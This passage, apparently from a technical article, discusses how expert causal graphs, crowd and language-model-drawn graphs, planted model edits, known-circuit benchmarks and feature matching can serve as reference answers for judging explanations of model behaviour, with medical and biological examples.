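In the voting example, data could help distinguish between the three experts' graphs. Expert 1's graph implies that A and C are independent once we account for B. Expert 2's graph implies that A and B are independent once we account for C, and expert 3's that B and C are independent once we account for A. With enough data, we would find that at most one of these independences holds, unless some of the variables are unrelated.

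Data could not separate expert 1 from someone who believed C → B → A, or from someone who believed that B causes both A and C. All three graphs imply the same single independence, that of A and C given B, so they are Markov-equivalent. The rules of probability allow us to write the same joint distribution in the form that each graph requires:

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)
= P(C) × P(B given C) × P(A given B)
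= P(B) × P(A given B) × P(C given B)

Any set of patient records that fits one of these formulas fits the others equally well, so more records of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement. But the graphs lead to different reference answers. If C is the outcome, A and B both cause it in the first graph, neither does in the second, and only B does in the third.

Graphs with many arrows can also be hard to test. If two experts draw every possible arrow but order the variables differently, neither graph implies any independences, so independence tests can't contradict either. To choose between graphs that imply the same independences, the evaluator needs an experiment, knowledge of the order of events, or extra assumptions, such as the shape of the noise distribution.

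### Scoring under several graphs

An evaluator can also leave the disagreement unresolved and score each explanation against every expert's graph. Bulbulia similarly advises investigators to report several graphs and analyse each one separately.

Suppose that three experts name different causes of an outcome. The first names A and B, the second A and C, and the third only C. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

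F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An explanation that names A and B scores 1 against the first expert. Against the second, half of its causes are right and it finds half of the expert's causes, so it scores 0.5. Against the third it scores 0. A majority vote on each cause keeps A and C, which two experts each accept, and drops B. The next table adds three other explanations:

| Explanation names | Expert 1 (A, B) | Expert 2 (A, C) | Expert 3 (C) | Average | Majority (A, C) |
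|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.8 |

The majority score for A and B is 0.5, which suggests that the explanation is half right, but the separate scores show that one expert would accept it completely and another would reject it completely. Similarly, the majority score for A and C is perfect, even though expert 1 considers half of that explanation wrong.

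Voting has an advantage if the experts' differences are mostly careless mistakes. If three experts are each right about 80% of causes and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90%. Reporting the full range of their answers would then make the reference look less certain than it is. The range also depends on the most unusual expert, so adding experts can widen it but never narrow it.

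If the experts disagree for good reasons, such as treating different kinds of patients, the separate scores are more informative. When two doctors each describe their own patients correctly, the majority graph may be wrong for both groups, and the evaluator should use the graph that matches the patient. Björkman, Loría and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery*, allow for such differences by learning several causal graphs from mixed data, one for each group of cases. On artificial data, answers from a simulated expert made the graphs more accurate.

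The separate scores also show which comparisons between explanations hold regardless of the expert. Naming A and C scores higher than naming A and B against the second and third experts' graphs, but lower against the first's. The disagreement doesn't affect the ranking of two explanation methods when one scores higher under every expert's graph. If the ranking changes with the expert, a benchmark that publishes only the majority score hides that the result is disputed.

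Scoring the experts against one another also helps. In this example, the first and second experts score 0.5, the first and third 0, and the second and third 0.67, for an average of 0.39. An explanation with an average score of 0.5 agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another on average.

An evaluator can handle lists of criteria in the same way. In T-FIX, the criteria are separate from the explanations, so the evaluator can swap one expert's list for another's and rerun only the judge's grouping and alignment stages. The earlier sepsis explanation scored 0.5, with full marks for the patient's age, temperature and heart rate. If a second physician left age off the list because it is a risk factor and not a sign of sepsis, the same explanation would score 2/6, or 0.33. The evaluator could then report both scores and name the criterion that accounts for the difference.

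## Can expert causal knowledge be used to judge explanations of large models?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a short medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly high. The model had to name one more symptom to ask about, and chose visual disturbances. This was sensible because the findings suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can disturb vision.

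An explanation of that answer could describe any of three causal structures:

| Structure | Example | How to check a claim about it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes in the world | Pre-eclampsia raises blood pressure | Medical knowledge, patient data and trials |
| Effects of input concepts on the output | The high blood pressure in the text makes the model suggest visual disturbances | Change the blood pressure in the text and rerun the model |
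| Computation inside the model | An internal representation of pre-eclampsia makes "visual disturbances" more likely | Change the model's internal activity and rerun it |

Doctors know about causes in the world, but treating patients doesn't teach them what a language model computes. They can still list which input concepts are worth changing and, if the evaluator wants total effects, which other concepts should change with them. LIBERTy uses a causal graph in this way.

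A feature attribution or concept-based explanation makes claims about how inputs affect the model's output, so its reference answer has to come from rerunning the model. Checking an account of the model's internals requires experiments on those internals. Free-text explanations are harder to judge because they often mix claims about the world with claims about the model. "High blood pressure in late pregnancy suggests pre-eclampsia" is a medical claim that a doctor can mark right or wrong. "I chose visual disturbances because of her blood pressure" is a claim about the model, and it would be false if the model gave the same answer for a patient with normal blood pressure. An evaluator could score the two kinds of claim separately, using the expert graph only for the medical claims.

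### The cost of a large graph

Large models answer questions on almost any subject, so even the medical score would need far bigger graphs than those in earlier sections. The number of pairs to judge rises from 28 with eight variables to 77,421 with 394.

The larger number comes from a real graph, which Lin and colleagues cite as evidence that crowds can build causal graphs at scale. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks*, recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In a first experiment, workers took an average of 68 seconds to judge one pair. At that speed, one expert could judge 28 pairs in about half an hour but would need 37 working weeks to judge 77,421.

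To avoid this, Berenberg and Bagrow had workers edit short chains of causes and effects. Workers first proposed and voted on eight starting chains, such as fear → sweating → dampness → mold → illness. Then 96 workers each saw one or more chains and added, deleted or reordered terms, and every edited chain joined the pool for later workers to edit. The final 1,567 chains contained 394 different terms and 1,329 different arrows. At the published rates, payments for the whole process totaled about $620.

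The researchers had no correct graph to compare this one with, so they surveyed 114 new workers about 100 pairs of terms. Most of them agreed with the arrows in the graph, including arrows that appeared in only a few chains. They also tended to see a causal link between terms that the graph connected only through a third term, but were much less likely to see one between terms further apart.

This shows that the graph is consistent with what other workers believe, but not that it is correct. In the first experiment, most workers saw a causal link in 80% of the established cause-and-effect pairs, but also in about 40% of pairs made by shuffling the same terms. Some shuffled pairs may really be related, because the terms came from a narrow range of subjects, but the researchers think workers also saw causes where there were none. The graph also has loops, with "knowledge causes discovery" appearing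 in 64 chains and "discovery causes knowledge" in 57.

The missing arrows are an even weaker basis for scoring. At most 1.7% of the pairs have an arrow, and no worker had to consider the rest one by one. The graph would be more useful as a list of candidates for specialists to review. Reviewing 1,329 arrows at 68 seconds each would take one person about 25 hours.

Specialists have built smaller graphs themselves. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) collected four recent ones in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. The largest shows how COVID-19 damages different organs and has 63 variables and 138 arrows. Building a graph of that size is a big project that covers only one disease, and a chatbot may be asked about many.

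### Which variables does a text contain?

Drawing a causal graph requires first choosing its variables. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his 72-year-old mother has been burning up since yesterday and isn't making sense, and asks whether this can wait until Monday. The chatbot tells him to take her to hospital now. A sepsis specialist would pick out age, fever and confusion. But the answer may also depend on the word "wait", the man's spelling, or the fact that he wrote about his mother rather than himself. A faithful explanation might have to include these factors, even though no medical graph would.

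How finely the evaluator divides the text also affects the reference answer. If either fever or confusion is enough for the model to send the woman to hospital, removing either one alone has an effect of 0, but removing a single concept that covers both, "signs of serious infection", has a large effect. The evaluator must also define the output as a variable, for example by recording only whether a reply of several paragraphs recommends emergency care.

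Existing benchmarks avoid most of this work. LIBERTy's designers chose the concepts before GPT-4o wrote the texts, and T-FIX has a fixed list of criteria for each of its seven tasks. Research on news reports also tends to start from a list. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (Koupaee, Bai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played four experts who looked for causal links between events. One concentrated on timing, one on people or things the events shared, one on preconditions and one on common sense. After up to three rounds of discussion, another copy of the model settled any disagreements.

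The researchers compared the results with labels for about 2,700 pairs of events, and averaged the F1 scores for causal and non-causal links. The score was 79 for the four experts, 76 for a discussion between copies without special roles, and 71 when GPT-4o drew the graph directly. Discussion and special roles both seemed to help. But the dataset supplied the events, so the result shows only that a language model can identify causal links fairly well between events it is given.

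Language models can suggest variables as well. Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2024) built *CausalChat*, a tool that asks GPT-4 for variables missing from a graph. For a possible link between poor access to healthy food and violent crime, GPT-4 proposed six common causes, including poverty, segregation and drug use. All six are plausible, but a longer list would probably be plausible too, so it's hard to know when to stop. Adding six variables to an eight-variable graph increases the number of pairs of variables from 28 to 91.

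### Language models as substitute experts

If specialists are too slow and expensive, a language model could draw the arrows too. Several studies have tested this on graphs that people had already drawn. Srivastava and colleagues used a method that asks the model which variables have no causes in the graph, then what each of these affects, and so on. They compared its results on Asia, the textbook graph of lung disease, with its results on four graphs published after the language model's training data ended:

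| Graph | Variables | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.93 |
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.05 |

They attribute much of the gap to memorisation. Given only the name of the dataset, GPT-4 could list every variable in a textbook graph about cancer and most of those in the Asia graph, but none of those in the newer graphs. Its failure on the newer graphs is weaker evidence than its success on the older ones, because the newer graphs don't have well-known names, and a model could have been trained on one without linking it to its name.

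The newer graphs are also harder in other ways. The Alzheimer's graph includes every arrow that at least two of five specialists drew. Their individual graphs differed substantially, so a sixth specialist might not have scored much above 0.56. On the 63-variable graph, algorithms that learned from data did no better than the language model, and combining the two raised the score only to 0.07. On the three smaller new graphs, the best combination scored between 0.67 and 0.73, better than either did alone.

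*CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 35 published causal graphs. The paper divided the number of errors by the number of true arrows, so lower is better and a graph with no arrows would score 1. When GPT-4o drew each graph in a single step, it averaged 0.65 on graphs with up to ten variables. Its average over all 35 was 1.0, no better than blank graphs would score, although it found about a third of the true arrows.

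Memory made a large difference to GPT-4o's results on the small graphs. The model averaged 0.06 on the two it could reproduce from memory and 0.80 on the others. It could also list most of the variables in Alarm, a 37-variable graph, but this didn't help it draw the arrows correctly.

Asking about each pair of variables separately produced worse graphs. GPT-4o missed only 18% of the true arrows but added about one and a half false arrows for every true one. Babakov and colleagues suspect that asking about two variables leads the model to exaggerate the link between them. The question format may also contribute, because pairwise questions lead even a perfect expert to add arrows for indirect causes. Asking about three variables at a time, which worked better for human annotators, produced even worse results here. It would also take about 10 million questions for a graph with 394 variables.

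OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models may well draw better graphs, but they have also had more opportunity to memorize the benchmarks. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly from memory but showed little or no memory of four other networks. *DMCD* (2026) found no sign that memorization explained its results. It tested whether a language model could complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind the benchmarks and identify each paper from a description of the variables. These tests are fairly weak evidence against memorization, because a model might remember a graph without remembering the paper it came from.

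A memorised graph, if correct, serves an evaluator as a reference answer just as well as one from a library. But a high score on Asia is weak evidence of how well the model would graph a disease that nobody has graphed before.

Shared errors are a more serious problem, because they can make a less accurate explanation method score higher than a better one. If one language model draws the graph and another writes the explanations, a false belief common in textbooks may appear in both. If the same model does both jobs, a high score may show only that it repeats itself. Lin and colleagues recommend treating language models as imperfect experts, with calibration, human review and checks on whether different models agree. Comparing models would catch random errors, but probably not an error they all learned from the same books.

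### Planting the answer in the model

Researchers can do without expert knowledge by changing the model so that they know why it gives an answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this with a framework called Causal Diagnosticity, which tests the metrics researchers use to decide whether an explanation is faithful.

For example, take the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" The researchers make two versions of a model:

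1. They edit one version to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer.
2. Both versions now answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version, and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is not.
4. The metric scores both explanations for the first version. It passes if the faithful one gets the higher score.

The overall result is a simple fraction:

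diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

A metric that guessed would get about 0.5. The tasks were checking facts, completing analogies between cities and countries, counting objects of a certain type, and answering questions that need several facts. These are some of the results for two models, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 9 billion:

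| What the metric does | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Several facts, Qwen | Several facts, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Cuts the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adds mistakes to the reasoning | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Rewords the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Compares which input words mattered for the answer and for the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

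None of the metrics was reliable. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well on Qwen but usually gave the wrong explanation the better score on Gemma. Rewording the reasoning was the most consistent metric, but it did only slightly better than guessing, and no metric did significantly better than guessing on questions that needed several facts. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting the reasoning short can leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, the same problem that arises when parts of images or medical records are deleted.

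Two other metrics scored close to 0 because they usually rate the two explanations equally, and a tie counts as a failure. Ties are common because these metrics can take only a few values. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they rated the wrong explanation higher.

The framework also depends on the edits having worked. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false fact in the prompt rather than changing the model's parameters. They checked these edits by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the other. It nearly always was for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because models strongly associate famous capitals with their countries. The analogy results, which include a score of 0.94 for one metric, are therefore hard to trust. Changing the model's parameters instead gave lower scores overall,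 though metrics that did well with one kind of edit tended to do well with the other.

Most of the explanations were written for the test rather than by the edited models, so the study measures how well the metrics work, not how often models' explanations are faithful. An evaluator could still plant a false medical fact in the same way and check whether a metric detects when the model's explanation omits it.

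### Networks with known circuits

Other researchers plant a whole computation in a neural network. A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that carries out a particular task. InterpBench is a collection of small networks, built like language models, whose circuits are known. The researchers start with a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", and a compiler turns it into a network. They then retrain the network so that its parameters resemble those of an ordinary model while each part still does the same job.

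Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one such network for *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Circuit-finding methods ranked its connections by importance, and each method's score was the chance that it ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it.

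The benchmark also includes four ordinary language models, for which nobody knows the true circuit. There, the researchers switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the whole model, so the researchers average the gap from 1 over circuits of different sizes. This is a removal-based metric applied to a model's parts instead of its inputs. On the task with names, it disagreed with the known circuit about which methods were good:

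| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, circuit unknown (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates each connection's effect from gradients, in steps between internal activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Does the same in steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Follows similarity between the parts' signals | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Replaces each connection's signal and measures the exact effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
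| Ranks connections at random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Measuring each connection's exact effect gave the best result on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and that it tests connections one at a time, which can miss what happens when several change together. The two columns also come from different networks, and one known circuit is a small sample. But anyone with only the GPT-2 results would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

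A second part of the benchmark shows a better way to use human knowledge of how to do a task. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the units add up to more than nine, and the researchers tested whether language models do the same. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. The researchers looked for the part of the model that might store whether a one is carried, copied its activity from 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25, and checked whether the answer changed from 42 to 32, as it should if the carried one disappeared.

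With the best method and the best layer of the model, the prediction was right 65% of the time for Llama-3.1 and 44% for Gemma-2. Similar tests on multiple-choice science questions found the model's representation of the answer itself with up to 100% accuracy. Perhaps these models don't add as people do, or perhaps the researchers looked in the wrong place. Either way, the human procedure served as a hypothesis about the model that an experiment could contradict. An expert graph could serve the same purpose. If doctors think that infection leads to organ failure and then to high lactate, researchers could look for those three variables inside a medical model before assuming it uses them.

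Finding the parts of a circuit doesn't explain what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for testing such explanations from 84 of InterpBench's networks, with labels for 163 parts. A language model receives the circuit and a few examples of its inputs and outputs. It examines each part, proposes what the part does, and runs an experiment to test the idea. If the experiment refutes the idea, the model tries again.

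Four language models took the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct label from five options for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at working out what the whole network did, with 83% correct. The models' written descriptions of the parts were much less accurate, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures usually came from incomplete or badly run experiments rather than unreasonable first guesses.

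These are the clearest reference answers for explanations of a model's internals, but the networks are tiny. Their circuits have about two parts on average and ten at most, and they perform tasks such as counting and sorting. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used other researchers' published interpretation of how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. Claude explained eight of the ten parts correctly, but this only means that it agreed with the interpretation, which it may have read. To avoid this problem in the main benchmark, Khan and colleagues had left out two tasks whose circuit is famous.

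### Checking a model's internals against known science

Anthropic's researchers used medical knowledge to judge whether their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached an answer involving pre-eclampsia made sense, because nobody had planted a circuit for the disease in the model. They traced the answer through features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a recognisable concept. Features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other findings increased the activity of features for pre-eclampsia, which led to features for other signs of the disease, including disturbed vision.

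When the researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts, another possible cause of the patient's pain. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on an internal step corresponding to pre-eclampsia. The researchers needed medical knowledge to recognise the step and to see that the new answer suited a different diagnosis, but the evidence that the step affected the output came from the experiment.

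Scoring the same account against a doctor's causal graph would have given it a misleadingly low score. Pre-eclampsia causes the high blood pressure, the headache and the liver damage, so the doctor's arrows run from the disease to these three findings. The arrows in the model run the other way, because the model infers the disease from the findings. Structural Hamming distance would count the three reversed arrows as three errors, although both graphs are correct.

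The example is also favourable. It concerns a single prompt, and the team says its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Biology offers a broader check because databases list what thousands of proteins contain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a model that learned from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. These features covered up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 15 for the model's individual neurons.

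*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) found similar matches in a model trained on DNA. Some of the model's features marked the boundaries between the protein-coding and noncoding parts of a gene. The training data didn't label these boundaries, so the model must have learned about them from the sequences.

A match like this shows that the model contains the information in a form researchers can read. It doesn't show that the model uses that feature to produce its output, since a feature can correlate with binding sites without affecting the model's predictions. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating the variables that controlled a language model's answers. Their models and tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that features can match human labels well without being especially good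 at explaining outputs. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and rerun the model, as Anthropic's team did.

A failed match is even harder to interpret, because the reference labels may be incomplete. One feature in *InterPLM* responded strongly to a protein that lacked the expected label, "Nudix box", in the main database. Another database did list this pattern for that protein, so the feature was right.

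### When the model is ahead of the experts

In that case, somebody else had already recorded the answer, but a model may also rely on something that no expert has written down. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire described its work with the biotechnology company Prima Mente on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The researchers found that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which were not an established sign of the disease.

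Suppose an evaluator had scored that explanation against the five specialists' Alzheimer's graph. The graph's 11 variables include age, sex, education and the sizes of parts of the brain, but nothing about DNA in the blood. An explanation that named only fragment length would have a precision of 0. One that named only the patient's phone number would also have a precision of 0, so the score wouldn't distinguish a discovery from an irrelevant detail. The specialists wouldn't have made a mistake, since nobody had asked them about fragment length.

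Adding fragment length to the graph afterwards would fix only this case. A more general precaution is to mark each claim as supported by the graph, contradicted by it, or not covered. The claim about fragment length would then be marked "not covered", and the evaluator could look for other evidence instead of deducting points. However, an explanation could avoid every penalty by naming only variables missing from the graph. Reporting the share of claims that the graph doesn't cover would reveal this.

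The Goodfire team looked for other evidence by building a simpler classifier from the fragment lengths and testing it on an independent group of patients, where it still worked. This makes it less likely that the pattern came from a quirk of the first group, such as how one laboratory handled its samples, and supports the claim that patients' fragment lengths carry information about Alzheimer's. The result doesn't show whether the original model used that information. To test that, researchers can change the lengths in the model's input and see whether its prediction changes.

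Neither test would show that fragment length causes Alzheimer's. Fragment length is more likely to be a consequence of the disease, just as high lactate is a consequence of organ failure. Specialists who accepted the finding might therefore add fragment length to their graph, with an arrow to it from the disease. An evaluator who counted only causes of the disease as correct would still mark the explanation wrong.
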